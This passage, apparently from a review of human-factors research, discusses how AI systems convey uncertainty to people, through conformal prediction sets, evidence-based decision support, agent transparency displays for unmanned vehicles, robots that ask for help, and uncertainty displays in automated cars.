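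On the hard distorted images, where the sets held about 91 labels, people with no help were right 52.2% of the time, as often as people shown the sets. People shown the best guess or the ten guesses did worse than people with no help. The system could have abstained on these images without making people less accurate.

The sets also held up better than the ten guesses under distortion, but designers can't count on this advantage. Distortion breaks the coverage guarantee, yet nine in ten of the sets Zhang and colleagues used for hard distorted images still contained the right label. The ten guesses contained it for 60% of the images with shorter sets and 20% of those with longer ones. In a blog post, *conformal prediction and people* (2024), one of the researchers wrote that the results are most informative where designers expect sets to hold up better than other displays under unexpected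 changes, but she doubted that designers would have a good idea of this in practice.

People did not seem to notice the benefit. Across all 16 images, participants shown sets earned slightly more than those shown either kind of guess, but offered to pay about the same for their display.

A set of answers may also be more useful than a single answer in cancer diagnosis. *Probing, Fusion, and Trustworthiness* (2026) found that when a model's first answer was wrong, the conformal set still contained the right one 79.7% of the time. One patient's set contained three breast cancer labels that differed over HER2, a protein that some treatments target. A doctor who saw the set would know to order another HER2 test before choosing a treatment. However, no doctors took part in the study, and longer sets would easily raise the 79.7%. Still, a set can be worth more than its effect on accuracy suggests.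 People in the labelling experiments had to choose an answer immediately, but a doctor can often use the alternatives to decide what to find out next.

### How length affects people

In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, people who saw sets of labels for hard ordinary photographs were right 74.2% of the time when the sets averaged 8, and 52.8% when they averaged about 51. The researchers suspect that long sets took too much mental effort. But the short and long sets were for different photographs, and a long set usually means the classifier was uncertain about the image. People may also have found those images harder, so the difference in accuracy doesn't show how much harm the length did.

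For *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) collected 194,407 answers from 2,751 people, who sorted 1,200 noisy images into 16 categories. They worked out every set of categories that conformal prediction could produce for each image with their classifier and past cases, and showed different sets to different people. Among sets that contained the right answer, people were more accurate with shorter ones, except on the easiest images.

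Shorter sets also leave out the right answer more often, so making them as short as possible isn't necessarily best. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez therefore propose choosing the coverage that makes people most accurate, instead of a conventional 90% or 95%. They test different coverage levels with real users. They assume that someone who fails to find the right answer in one set would also fail with a longer one, so each response gives information about several levels.

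A short set could also signal confidence and a long one doubt, but there is little evidence that people read length that way. In Cresswell and colleagues' trial, people with conformal sets chose an answer from the set 95%, 92% and 99% of the time in the three tasks, close to the stated coverage of 94%, 92% and 98%. People with top-three lists chose from the list at rates up to three percentage points above the stated coverage. The researchers suggest that varying length may show people when to trust a set, but participants had the coverage figure on screen and could have followed that instead.

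People also took longer over cases with long sets, but so did the group with no help, who saw no sets, so the extra time was not necessarily a response to the warning. In Zhang and colleagues' study, half of the 26 people in the conformal group who said they trusted the predictions focused on the labels at the top, which had the highest scores. A designer who wants to convey confidence should probably state it next to each answer.

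Other studies also suggest that more alternatives bring limited gains. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), people consulted one, three or five AI advisers. When they predicted incomes, three advisers raised accuracy from about 70.6% to 73.7%, but five were not significantly better than one. The number of advisers did not significantly affect predictions about reoffending. This is only indirect evidence about sets, because several advisers can give the same answer, and their agreement is useful information.

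If a set is too long, the system can ask the user for information that would shorten it. Some robots use the size of a prediction set to decide when to ask. *Right-Sizing Communication and Recommendation Set Size in AI-Assisted Search* (2026) offers a theory of how users should balance the effort of explaining what they want against relying on the set they receive.

### Making people choose from the set

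Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez also tested whether people should be free to reject the set. In the strict version of their system, participants had to choose an answer from the set, while in the lenient version they could also select "Other" and name any category. On their own, people were right 76.0% of the time and the classifier 84.8%.

The strict version led to more correct answers at every competitive level of coverage. People with the lenient version were not good at judging when to choose an answer outside the set. They sometimes did so when the set lacked the right answer, but more often they got an image wrong even though the set contained the right answer.

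The strict version worked for a task with a fixed list of categories and equal penalties for every mistake, but it can also cause errors that average accuracy hides. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez, 2024) examines cases where people would have been right on their own but can't give the right answer because the set excludes it. Suppose a set misses the right answer in 10 cases out of 100, and the user would have been right in 6 of those. The strict version causes 6 errors, even if it prevents more than 6 elsewhere. Straitouri and colleagues describe a method that keeps such harm below a limit the designer sets, and they found a trade-off between reducing it and improving accuracy.

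The strict version would be a poor choice for the vehicle's operator. If a ship's crew had told the operator that the vehicle was leaking, the operator could not enter "fault", because the software had left it out of the set. Such extra knowledge is often the reason for keeping a person involved.

### Evidence for and against each option

A conformal set narrows the answers but gives the user no reason to choose one over another. In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, Miller (2023) proposes that decision-support systems should give users those reasons instead of a recommendation. He compares two hypothetical friends with equally good judgement. Bluster always tells you what to do, even when unsure, and then defends that advice. Prudence asks what you are considering and gives you the evidence for and against it. When Miller asked the audience at a talk which friend they would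 prefer, only three out of more than 100 people chose Bluster.

Miller calls the second approach evaluative AI, or hypothesis-driven support. He argues that people trying to explain something surprising come up with several hypotheses, look for evidence about each, and revise their views as they go. A recommendation can interrupt this process by fixing their attention on one hypothesis. Without a recommendation, people should be less likely to follow a wrong answer or dismiss a right one. Miller intends the approach for infrequent decisions with medium or high stakes, where a person is accountable and has time to explore. It would suit an operator deciding whether to abort a mission, but not a driver in fog.

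One way to measure the evidence is the weight of evidence. For a hypothesis h and an observation x, it is

log(P(x | h) ÷ P(x | not h))

The first probability is how likely the observation is if the hypothesis is true, and the second is how likely it is if the hypothesis is false. The weight of evidence is positive when the observation supports the hypothesis and negative when it counts against it. In the earlier example, the vehicle slowed down a few metres below the surface, which was four times as likely if it was moving to safe depth as under any other explanation. The weight of evidence for a move to safe depth is therefore log 4, or about 1.39. For the position fix, the observation is 3.1 times as likely if the hypothesis is false, so the weight is about −1.13.

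These weights measure how far an observation should change the operator's mind, but not how likely the hypothesis was beforehand. Suppose another observation is four times as likely if the vehicle has a fault. Its weight is also 1.39, but it raises the probability of a fault only from 5% to about 17%. An operator who sees strong evidence for a fault but not the starting probability may conclude that a fault is likely.

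Le, Miller and colleagues (2024) tested the approach in *Towards the New XAI*. They asked 302 people to judge whether 12 houses had a low, medium or high price, based on six features such as age, location and quality of construction. Participants divided 100 points between the three prices to show how likely they thought each one was. Everyone saw the features. One group also saw the model's prediction and the weights of evidence for it. Another saw the same evidence but not the prediction. The hypothesis-driven group saw the evidence for and against all three prices, but no prediction.

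The researchers chose the houses so that the model was wrong about half of them. They compared people's answers with the model's to measure over-reliance and under-reliance, even in the groups that never saw the prediction.

| What participants saw | Over-reliance | Under-reliance | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and evidence for it | 73.9% | 17.8% | 0.29 |
| The same evidence, with the prediction hidden | 54.2% | 41.3% | 0.30 |
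| Evidence for and against all three prices | 53.3% | 24.4% | 0.27 |

The Brier score is the average squared difference between people's stated likelihoods and the truth, so lower is better. The hypothesis-driven group scored slightly but significantly better than the other groups and took no longer. Compared with the group that saw a prediction, its over-reliance was 20.6 percentage points lower and its under-reliance was 6.6 points higher, both significant differences.

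Le and colleagues consider the rise in under-reliance a small drawback, which is reasonable when the model is wrong half the time, but few designers would deploy such a model. If a model is instead right in a share q of cases, and people agree with its right and wrong answers at the same rates as in the experiment, removing the recommendation loses 6.6q correct decisions per 100. It gains at most 20.6(1 − q), and only if everyone who avoids the model's wrong answer finds the right one. The loss equals this maximum gain when q is about 0.76, so people would make more correct decisions with the recommendation if the model is right more often than that. This threshold is only a rough guide, because people might behave differently with a more reliable model. Removing the recommendation could still be worthwhile above it if following a wrong recommendation does more harm than ignoring a right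 one.

People still relied on the model when its prediction was hidden. The hypothesis-driven group gave the model's wrong answer more than half the time, because the evidence came from the same model. In a separate experiment, 95 people explained their choices in writing. The hypothesis-driven group, who saw evidence for every price, noticed when two options had about equal support, and they used the evidence more than the other groups did. But for one expensive house, all the evidence supported a medium price, and everyone in that group chose medium.

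Three prices and six features produce 18 weights for each house, so the approach would become unmanageable with dozens of hypotheses. Le and colleagues suggest that conformal prediction could narrow these to a smaller set worth examining. For the underwater vehicle, a 90% set would give the operator evidence about the position fix and the move to safe depth, but not about the fault.

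## Uncertainty about plans and their outcomes

An operator who knows why the underwater vehicle is ascending still has to decide where to send it next. Suppose it must reach a pick-up point within 60 minutes, and the software has found two routes. Route A takes 50 minutes if the current is weak and 70 if it is strong. Route B is sheltered and takes 58 minutes either way. The software estimates a 0.2 probability that the current is strong.

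The strength of the current, like the cause of the ascent, is an uncertain fact about the world. Uncertainty about a plan concerns what will happen if the vehicle follows it, and whether another plan would be better. Route A takes 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 70 = 54 minutes on average, so software that ranks routes by average time will recommend it. But route A has a 20% chance of missing the deadline, and route B has none. With a 75-minute deadline, the current would be just as uncertain, but the vehicle would arrive in time by either route.

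Which plan is better depends on the goal as well as the facts, and the operator may have information about the goal that the software lacks. For example, a ship's captain might have radioed the operator to say that the ship can wait. To judge a recommended plan, the operator needs to know which goal and assumptions the software used, and how likely the plan is to succeed.

### Three levels and a layer of doubt

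Much of the research on this problem uses the Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model, which Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory proposed in 2014. An agent here is software or a robot that plans or acts with some independence. It is transparent to the extent that the operator can understand what it is doing, why, and what will result. The model's levels are based on Endsley's three levels of situation awareness.

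| Level | What the agent shows | Example for the vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Its current state, goal and plan | "Taking route A to the pick-up point." |
| 2 | Its reasons and the constraints it considered | "Route A is shorter." |
| 3 | The outcome it predicts | "Arrival in 50 minutes." |
| Uncertainty | What it does not know and what it assumed instead | "Current unknown. The estimate assumes that it is weak." |

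The original model placed uncertainty inside level 3, because every prediction is uncertain to some degree. Later experiments made it a separate fourth layer, often written "U", to measure its effect. The levels are independent, so a display can include one without the others (Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues, *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness*, 2018). In *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact*, a 2017 review for Australia's defence department, Bhaskara notes a suggestion from the model, untested at the time, that an operator in a hurry may need only the proposed action and its predicted outcome.

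### A recommended plan and a back-up

Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016), in *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management*, tested the model with people who directed a team of unmanned vehicles on simulated military missions. For each mission, an agent recommended plan A and offered plan B as a back-up. Participants completed eight missions at each of three levels of transparency. In three of every eight, plan B was better because of information that the agent lacked but participants could find in their messages, such as a change in the commander's intentions.

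At the lowest level, the agent only stated its plans. At the next level, it added its reasons, in text and in a wheel whose wedges stood for factors such as speed and sensor coverage. The highest level added predictions and their uncertainty. A wedge or a vehicle's icon became see-through if the agent was unsure about it, and the agent might state in the text that the effect of fog on speed was uncertain.

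Bhaskara reports how often people accepted plan A when it was better and rejected it when it was worse. The last column below combines these two rates, given that the agent was right in five of eight missions.

| What the agent showed | Accepted a correct plan A | Rejected a wrong plan A | All choices correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans only | 76% | 55% | 68% |
| Plans and reasons | 87% | 67% | about 80% |
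| Plans, reasons, predictions and uncertainty | 89% | 81% | 86% |

Someone who always accepted plan A would have been right 62.5% of the time, and people using their own judgment did better than that at every level of transparency. Mercado and colleagues found no increase in workload or response time as transparency rose.

The increase from 67% to 81% is the best sign in this experiment that showing uncertainty helped. People did not also reject more of the agent's correct plans, as they would have if they had become more suspicious of it in general. But each person saw only three wrong recommendations at each level, so 14 percentage points is less than half a mission per person. Bhaskara describes the increase as statistically significant, but *Visualization Techniques for Transparent Human‒Agent Interface Designs* (Cha, Barnes and Chen, 2019), by two of the original researchers and a colleague,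 treats performance at the two upper levels as equal and says that the uncertainty display had minimal effect. Even if the increase was real, the predictions may have caused it, since the highest level introduced predictions and uncertainty together.

A second experiment separated them. In *The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance*, Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues (2020) gave 53 students a similar task, again with a back-up plan that was better in three of eight missions. The lowest transparency level now included reasons, the middle one added predictions, and the highest added uncertainty. The students again made the most correct choices at the highest level, and their reported workload did not rise, though they took longer to decide.

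However, the significant differences the researchers reported in correct choices were between the highest and lowest levels, whose displays differed in predictions as well as uncertainty. To show that the uncertainty layer improved decisions, operators would have to choose correctly more often at the highest level than at the middle one, and the reported results do not establish that they did. The two experiments support giving operators more information about a plan, but neither isolates a benefit from telling them what the agent is unsure of.

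### Conflicting results on trust and awareness

Selkowitz and colleagues studied the same layers with a robot that carries supplies for an infantry squad. Participants watched for threats in a simulated environment while following the robot on a display with four versions. The most complete version showed uncertainty with faded blocks. For example, one solid red block and one faded one meant that the robot would certainly use a little of a resource and might use more. The researchers paused the simulation at intervals to ask participants what the robot was doing, why, and what would happen next.

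| | Mercado and colleagues | Stowers and colleagues | Selkowitz and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant's job | Choose between two plans | Choose between two plans | Follow a robot and watch for threats |
| Added at the highest level | Predictions and uncertainty | Uncertainty | Uncertainty |
| Trust | Trust in the agent's decisions highest at the highest level | Trust in its analysis highest with uncertainty, trust in its suggestions highest without | Highest without uncertainty |
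| Usability ratings | Higher at both upper levels than at the lowest | Lowest with uncertainty | Not measured |
| Situation awareness | Not measured | Not measured | Highest without uncertainty |

The conflict depends partly on how the statistics are read. In Selkowitz's experiment, people understood the robot's reasons better, predicted its future state better and trusted it more when the display showed predictions than when it stopped at reasons. With uncertainty added, their scores no longer differed significantly from those at any other level. But the fall in trust when uncertainty was added was itself not significant, so the results don't show that uncertainty cancelled the benefit. Summarising two of the group's studies in *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness*, Chen, Barnes and colleagues (2017) concluded more cautiously that trust rose with transparency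 up to a point and that adding uncertainty did not raise it further.

The researchers also measured trust differently. Mercado and colleagues analysed it after people's first block of missions, while Stowers and colleagues followed it over time and controlled for people's existing attitudes to automation. Both asked separately about trust in the agent's analysis and trust in its decisions. A single trust score would not show the difference if a person thought better of an agent's analysis for admitting a gap but worse of the recommendation based on that analysis, as someone reasonably could.

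### Clutter, task and drawing

Bhaskara suggests that too much information may overwhelm operators. Consistent with this, the students in the second plan experiment took longest with the fullest display and rated it the least usable. But overload alone doesn't explain these results, because the students' reported workload stayed the same and they made their best decisions with that display.

The task probably matters more. Participants in the plan experiments had to accept or reject something, so a doubtful prediction could change what they did. Those who followed the squad robot had no plan to choose, so knowing that it might use a second unit of battery only gave them one more thing to remember. Cha and colleagues offer a related explanation, that a soldier beside the robot needs to understand its status at a glance, whereas someone planning the defence of a base has time for detail.

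The two plan experiments also used different drawings. In the first, each plan had its own wheel, one above the other, so people had to compare them wedge by wedge, and they made little use of the map. For the second, the researchers placed both plans on shared scales for time, coverage, fuel and capability. A hollow circle marked an uncertain value, and yellow text nearby gave the cause of the uncertainty and the agent's assumption. In one message, people read that the length of a search was uncertain and that the agent assumed it would find the man quickly.

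A message like this may be more useful than a faded icon because the operator can check it, though neither experiment compared the text with the graphics. An operator who knows that the man is probably hiding has a specific reason to doubt the plan. Cha and colleagues conclude from the second experiment that it was useful to mark an outcome as uncertain without giving a number, especially when the display could explain the cause. However, the agent can warn only about gaps that it can detect. Its wrong recommendations in these experiments came from information it did not have, and an agent may be unable to detect that such information exists.

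An experiment by Wright and colleagues shows how an ambiguous detail can undo the benefit of a clear one. Participants guided a convoy through a simulated city, and an agent sometimes recommended changing the route. They accepted fewer wrong recommendations when the agent gave a reason, such as dense fog ahead. This improvement disappeared when the agent also said how old the information was, for example an hour. Participants then had to work out whether the report of fog was still accurate. They trusted the agent least when it gave only the reason, even though they accepted the fewest wrong recommendations in that case, so a designer who chose the display by trust ratings would have picked a worse one.

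That result came from people who had little information about the alternative route. When participants in a second experiment had information about both routes, the benefit of reasons depended on the person, according to Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues. People who described themselves as less prone to complacency did better than others when the agent gave reasons, but the reasons seemed to hurt the more complacent group more than they helped anyone.

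An agent's mistakes can also affect users more than anything on its display. In a later study of the squad robot, described by Cha and colleagues, the robot sometimes misinterpreted the squad's actions. For example, it might respond as though the soldiers were under fire when they lay down to crawl under an obstacle. After such errors, people rated the robot as less reliable even while it was making none, though this effect faded as it continued to behave well. They also became less confident in their own ability to judge its reliability. Showing more of the robot's underlying logic had no effect on their performance, their workload or their understanding of what it did and why.

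### Confidence in the recommended plan

None of these displays gave the agent's overall confidence that plan A was better than plan B. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) tested a display that did, in an experiment with 131 students. Each student completed 200 missions, choosing between two vehicles based on travel time, fuel use and how easily others could detect them. The agent's recommendation was right in 75% of missions. About half the students also saw whether the agent was "highly" or "somewhat" confident, and had learned in training that these meant 90% and 60%.

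The confidence labels had no overall effect on accuracy, speed, workload, trust or usability ratings, though people did use them. When the agent was only somewhat confident, people rejected more of its wrong recommendations, but also more of its correct ones, and took longer to decide.

This brought no gain because even the lower label meant a 60% chance that the recommended plan was the better of the two, so accepting it was still the better choice. Among 100 recommendations with that label, 60 are right and 40 wrong, so someone who becomes warier and rejects an extra tenth of each group loses 6 correct choices and gains 4. The label could improve decisions only by prompting people to check the plan and find the error, and on average they did not get better at telling right recommendations from wrong ones.

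The paper contrasts this with a 2006 experiment by McGuirl and Sarter, in which pilots received advice about ice on an aircraft and did better when it came with confidence information. High-confidence advice was right 89% of the time, and low-confidence advice 25%. If both kinds were equally common and there were only two possible answers, a pilot who always followed the advice would be right 57% of the time, and one who reversed the low-confidence advice would be right 82% of the time. A confidence figure for a plan is most useful when it can fall low enough to make the back-up the better choice.

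In the 2024 experiment, the students were faster and more accurate, and reported less workload, when a fuller display showed more of the agent's reasoning. The display charted how each plan scored on travel time, fuel use and detectability, and which conditions the agent had taken into account. If the agent had overlooked rain on a vehicle's path, the rain symbol was missing from the chart. The students were more accurate because they accepted more correct recommendations. They were no better at rejecting wrong ones, although the display contained the clues they needed, and they became more inclined to agree with the agent overall.

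A recommendation may discourage people from checking the system's information. In *Deciphering automation transparency*, participants decided faster and more accurately when the system recommended a vehicle, but they became worse at judging whether its information was accurate. This partly supports Miller's argument for giving people evidence instead of a recommendation. However, extra information significantly improved people's choices only when it came with a recommendation, which counts against the argument.

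### Reviews of agent transparency

By 2017, Bhaskara had found five studies that varied how transparent an agent was. She concluded that showing an agent's reasons seemed to improve performance, but that adding its predictions or uncertainty did not reliably improve it further. Later reviews cover many more experiments and mostly favour transparency. One systematic review of 17 experiments found a trend towards better performance. The results were most promising when people responded to an agent's proposals or supervised it.

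The largest meta-analysis, by Sargent and colleagues in 2023, pooled 89 experiments. It found a large benefit to accuracy and a medium one to speed, according to *Transparent systems, opaque results*. *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation* notes that the meta-analysis also found possible over-reliance when the system was wrong. The fuller display in the 2024 student experiment had a similar drawback, making people more inclined to agree but no better at catching errors.

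Rajabiyazdi, in *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency*, combined ten studies and could not conclude that transparency improves task performance on average, but ten varied studies may be too few to detect an effect. The larger analysis counted raw data, confidence ratings and instructions about an algorithm as forms of transparency, so its average doesn't isolate the effect of stating uncertainty.

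In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025) pooled their own group's experiments on choosing unmanned vehicles. Overall, higher transparency improved accuracy, trust and speed and reduced workload. In their new experiments, however, a fuller display made people faster but no more accurate. When people could choose how much to see on each mission, they asked for the fuller display on 41% of missions, more often when a mission seemed difficult, but not when more was at stake. Having this choice didn't make their decisions more accurate than a fixed display did.

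Other experiments on the same kind of task suggest who benefits and when. In *The benefits of automation transparency* (2025), transparency helped people who scored high on attention control but not those who scored low. In *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, people were less accurate with 12 seconds to decide than with 25, and a fuller display improved accuracy but did not make up for the lost time. Transparency may also have a drawback. In *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes* (2021), Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues found that with more transparency, people checked the advice less often and were no more accurate. Operators may assume that a well-explained plan needs no checking.

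### Robots that ask which plan to follow

In all these experiments, a person had to judge every plan or keep watching the robot. A robot can save that effort by acting alone when one plan is clearly best and asking when several remain. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) describes such a method for robots that plan with a language model.

A person tells a kitchen robot to put the bowl in the microwave, but there are two bowls on the counter, one metal and one plastic. The robot's language model writes several possible next actions as a multiple-choice question, with a final option for "something not listed here", and assigns each option a probability. The robot keeps every option whose probability passes a threshold, which the designers set by conformal prediction from past instructions with known correct actions. If one option remains, the robot carries it out, and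 if two or more remain, it stops and asks the person to choose.

In an invented example, the robot gives the plastic bowl a probability of 0.62 and the metal one 0.30. Both exceed the threshold of 0.25, so the robot asks which bowl the person means. If the person had said "the plastic bowl", the robot might have given that bowl a probability of 0.95 and would have gone ahead without asking.

A robot that can ask for help needs two scores, its success rate and its help rate, which is the share of cases in which it asks. It can be very successful if it always asks, but then it saves nobody any work, and if it never asks, it makes every mistake its planner makes. Conformal prediction lets designers set a target success rate in advance, such as 85%, and then try to reach it with as few questions as possible. Ren and colleagues reported that their robots reached the target success rates while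 needing 10–24% less help than the alternatives they tested.

The success rate also depends on the person who answers. Suppose a robot receives 100 instructions and has a target success rate of 85%. In 60 cases it keeps a single option, which is right 52 times. In the other 40 it asks the person to choose from a list, which includes the right option 33 times. If the person always recognises the right option, the robot chooses correctly in 52 + 33 = 85 cases. If they pick it only 90% of the time, the total falls to about 82. The robot can also fail after a correct choice, for example by dropping a bowl it was asked to move.

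Longer tasks make the target harder to meet. If the right action is among the robot's options 95% of the time at each step, and the steps are independent, it will be among them at every step of a five-step task only 0.95⁵ ≈ 77% of the time. Ren and colleagues therefore calibrated whole sequences. They scored each past task by its least certain correct step, because a threshold low enough to keep that step will keep all the other correct steps.

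Later work has tried to reduce unnecessary questions. In 2024, Mullen and Manocha combined the language model's confidence with an estimate of whether each action was feasible in the robot's surroundings, so that the robot need not ask about, say, a bowl that isn't there. In real-world tests at a 70% success rate, the robot asked for help about a third less often than with earlier methods. In *Introspective Planning*, Liang, Zhang and Fisac had the planner retrieve written explanations of how people had chosen safe plans in similar cases. They found that this improved safety and reduced unnecessary questions.

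A robot that asks only when it is unsure will still make mistakes when it is confident. The agent in the two plan experiments was wrong in three missions out of eight because it lacked information about a change in the situation. A robot in that position might well keep a single plan and never ask, even though the person could have corrected it.

The standard threshold also treats all mistakes as equally costly, as it does when it leaves a possible fault out of the vehicle operator's set. Suppose a question costs the person 1 unit of effort, they always answer correctly, and a wrong action does L units of harm. If the robot's best option has a probability p of being right, acting without asking has an expected cost of (1 − p)L. The robot should ask when this is more than 1, which means when

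If the wrong choice means fetching an unwanted cup (L = 2), the robot should go ahead without asking whenever it is more than 50% sure. If it means heating a metal bowl in the microwave (L = 50), the robot should ask unless it is at least 98% sure. At 95%, it should ask even though only the plastic bowl passes the conformal threshold.

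## Drivers who must take over and passengers who need not

A kitchen robot that is unsure which bowl to heat can stop and wait for an answer, but a car at motorway speed can't, so its designers have to prepare the person inside before the software reaches its limits. How much that person needs to know depends on what they can do in response. In a car with conditional automation, the driver may read or watch a film but must take over when the car signals. In a more highly automated car, everyone inside is a passenger, and the software has to handle problems without their help.

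Under the earlier rule for reporting thresholds, the more good a true report can do, the less sure the system needs to be before making it. Suppose a car may be approaching a stretch of road it can't handle. If a warned driver avoids 99 units of harm, and looking up needlessly does 1 unit of harm, the car should warn them at any probability above 1%. If a passenger can't take over and gains nothing from the same warning, no probability is high enough to justify it. In practice the benefit is rarely zero, since a passenger may be able to press a stop button or decide not to use such a car again.

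The driver studies described here measured what people did in simulators. The passenger studies collected only ratings from people who watched a ride on a screen. In the one pedestrian study, people walked across a virtual street, but the reported results came only from questionnaires and interviews.

### Preparing a driver to take over

Beller, Heesen and Vollrath (2013), in *Improving the Driver–Automation Interaction*, tested a simple signal in a driving simulator. While drivers worked on other tasks, a drawing of an uncertain face appeared among the car's instruments whenever the situation was unclear. When the automation failed, drivers with the symbol kept a longer time to collision than a comparison group without it. They also trusted the system more and knew more about its fallibility.

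In the same year, Helldin, Falkman and colleagues published a simulator experiment with 59 drivers. One group saw a seven-bar display that continuously showed how well the car could drive itself in snow. These drivers took over faster than the control group, although they had spent more time looking away from the road. They also trusted the automation less.

The most detailed results come from *Automation Transparency* (Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues, 2019). The 34 participants spent 20 minutes in a simulated car that drove itself along a motorway at 70 mph while they searched for targets on a tablet. Fog reduced visibility from about a kilometre to about 90 metres at its thickest. Fog also scatters the pulses from a car's distance sensors, so the researchers treated it as a source of uncertainty for the car.

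Only one group saw the display, a beating heart with a number beside it. The heart rate rose from 50 beats per minute in clear conditions to 140 in the thickest fog, and the screen flashed red for half a second at each increase. Near the end of the drive, 40 seconds after the fog had thickened, the car prompted everyone to take over. A stopped vehicle was seven seconds ahead, and another car was passing on the right.

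| Measure after the request | With the heartbeat | Without it | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest time to collision | 2.77 s | 1.64 s | Yes |
| Strongest sideways acceleration | 1.64 m/s² | 2.45 m/s² | Yes |
| Time until the driver first steered, braked or accelerated | 2.09 s | 2.36 s | No |

Drivers with the heartbeat display therefore took over more safely and less abruptly, but not reliably faster. Even if the difference of about a quarter of a second was real, it would not account for an extra 1.1 seconds before a collision. At 70 mph, the stopped vehicle was about 220 metres away when the car asked for help, more than twice as far as drivers could see. Preparation probably mattered more than speed, since drivers who already knew about the car on their right were better placed to choose between braking and changing lanes.

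Two other measurements support this explanation. When the fog thickened, the share of time that people with the display spent looking at the road rose by about 22 percentage points, while the control group's barely changed. The display group also answered more questions about the traffic correctly in a surprise test halfway through, when the simulation was frozen and the screens were blank.

Kunze and colleagues suggest that the search task kept both groups alert, which could explain why Kunze's team did not find the faster takeovers that Helldin's group reported. A display might do more to speed up the reactions of a bored or drowsy driver.

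As with the vibrating belt that Krüger and colleagues tested, the benefit may have come from an earlier warning. The displayed heart rate rose 40 seconds before the takeover request, and a plain message such as "watch the road" might have worked just as well. The display also converted visibility into a heart rate rather than a probability, so a driver who saw 140 could not tell whether the chance of a failure was 1% or 50%. Since the car failed only once, when the heart rate was at its maximum, we don't know whether drivers would keep looking up after dozens of foggy trips on which nothing happened.

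### Why one display raised trust and another lowered it

Trust rose with the drawing of an uncertain face and fell with the seven bars. In *Longitudinal effects of visualizing uncertainty of situation detection and prediction*, Jansen, Colley and colleagues (2025) suggest that the bars may have lowered trust because they did not explain why the car was uncertain, but the face did not explain this either. They also cite a 2022 study by Peintner and colleagues in which both bars and percentages reduced trust.

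The face itself may have raised trust. Kunze and colleagues expected their humanlike heartbeat to raise trust when conditions were good, but it did not. They infer that a display has this effect only if people easily recognise a human feature in it, such as a face. If so, the face raised trust partly for reasons that had little to do with how well the car could drive.

Another possible reason is the share of each drive during which the car expressed doubt. The face appeared only in unclear situations, so its absence could reassure drivers the rest of the time. The bars were always visible, and the drive took place in snow. An invented example shows how one display could produce both results:

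| | Clear road | Fog |
|---|---|---|
| How reliable the car is | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| Driver's trust without a display | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Driver's trust with a display | 0.90 | 0.50 |

Without a display, the driver under-trusts the car by 0.15 on a clear road and over-trusts it by 0.30 in fog. The display reduces the gap on a clear road to 0.05 and removes the gap in fog. If 90% of the drive is clear, average trust rises from 0.80 to 0.9 × 0.90 + 0.1 × 0.50 = 0.86. If 75% of it is foggy, average trust falls from 0.80 to 0.25 × 0.90 + 0.75 × 0.50 = 0.60. A researcher studying the first drive would report that the display raised trust, and one studying the second would report that it lowered trust, even though the driver's trust fits the car equally well in both cases.

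This may not be what happened, because the experiments differed in many other ways. But it shows why an average trust rating is a poor test of an uncertainty display. A manufacturer that chose a display by its trust ratings would reject the seven bars, although the people who saw them took over faster. Their lower trust may have been more accurate, since people should trust a car less if it struggles in snow.

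Kunze and colleagues checked whether trust fell at the right moments by asking people during the drive how far they trusted the car, as a percentage. With the heartbeat display, trust fell as the fog thickened and rose as it cleared. Without it, trust stayed about the same, although everyone could see the fog. A driver may well notice fog without knowing how it affects the car's sensors, so the display gave them information they could not get by looking at the road.

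### The cost of watching a display

The heartbeat display also had drawbacks. People who used it reported significantly more effort than the control group, although their answers to the other workload questions did not differ significantly. In interviews, they particularly disliked having to keep checking for changes. They completed fewer searches on the tablet than the control group even in clear conditions, when there was no uncertainty to display. In the period before the takeover, they spent about 12% of their time looking at the heart instead of the road or the task.

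Helldin's drivers, by contrast, looked at the road less, presumably because they used the bars to judge when they could look away. A driver may want this freedom from an automated car, but it is safe only if the display is right. If the bars had stayed high as the car approached a hazard it could not detect, the drivers who relied on them most would have been the least prepared. The published results from these experiments do not cover that case.

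An uncertainty display demands less of drivers if they don't have to look at an extra screen. Kunze's group later tried a strip of lights and a vibrating seat, which can signal a change while the driver is looking elsewhere. *An Eye Gaze Heatmap Analysis of Uncertainty Head-Up Display Designs* (2024) evaluates another approach, which shows the driver's non-driving activity on the windscreen. It compares three designs intended to guide the driver's gaze from that activity back to the road.

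### One line for every other car

A passenger in a highly automated car never has to take over, so safer takeovers can't be the reason for a display. Designers usually hope it will help passengers understand the car and trust it to the right degree. Colley, Speidel and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Effects of Uncertain Trajectory Prediction Visualization in Highly Automated Vehicles* by showing on the windscreen where the car expected other vehicles to go.

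In the first of two online studies, 280 people in the United States each watched one two-minute video of a simulated ride through a city. Most saw a path in front of each vehicle, drawn as a line, a double line or a widening cone. Some of the paths changed from blue to red to show falling certainty, some faded out, some did both and some did neither. These combinations made 12 designs, and a thirteenth group saw no paths.

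The designs made no significant difference to trust, perceived safety or mental workload, and none did significantly better than showing nothing. With about 21 people in each group, the study could easily have missed small effects. People who saw fading paths rated their understanding slightly lower (13.1) than those whose paths did not fade (13.9). One person said the double lines could be mistaken for headlights.

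Colley and colleagues conclude in the body of their paper that no design was clearly the best. They write in the abstract that colour conveys uncertainty best, but this experiment doesn't establish that. They chose a coloured line for their next study partly because of earlier work on colour by Kunze's group, and left out transparency because of its lower understanding scores.

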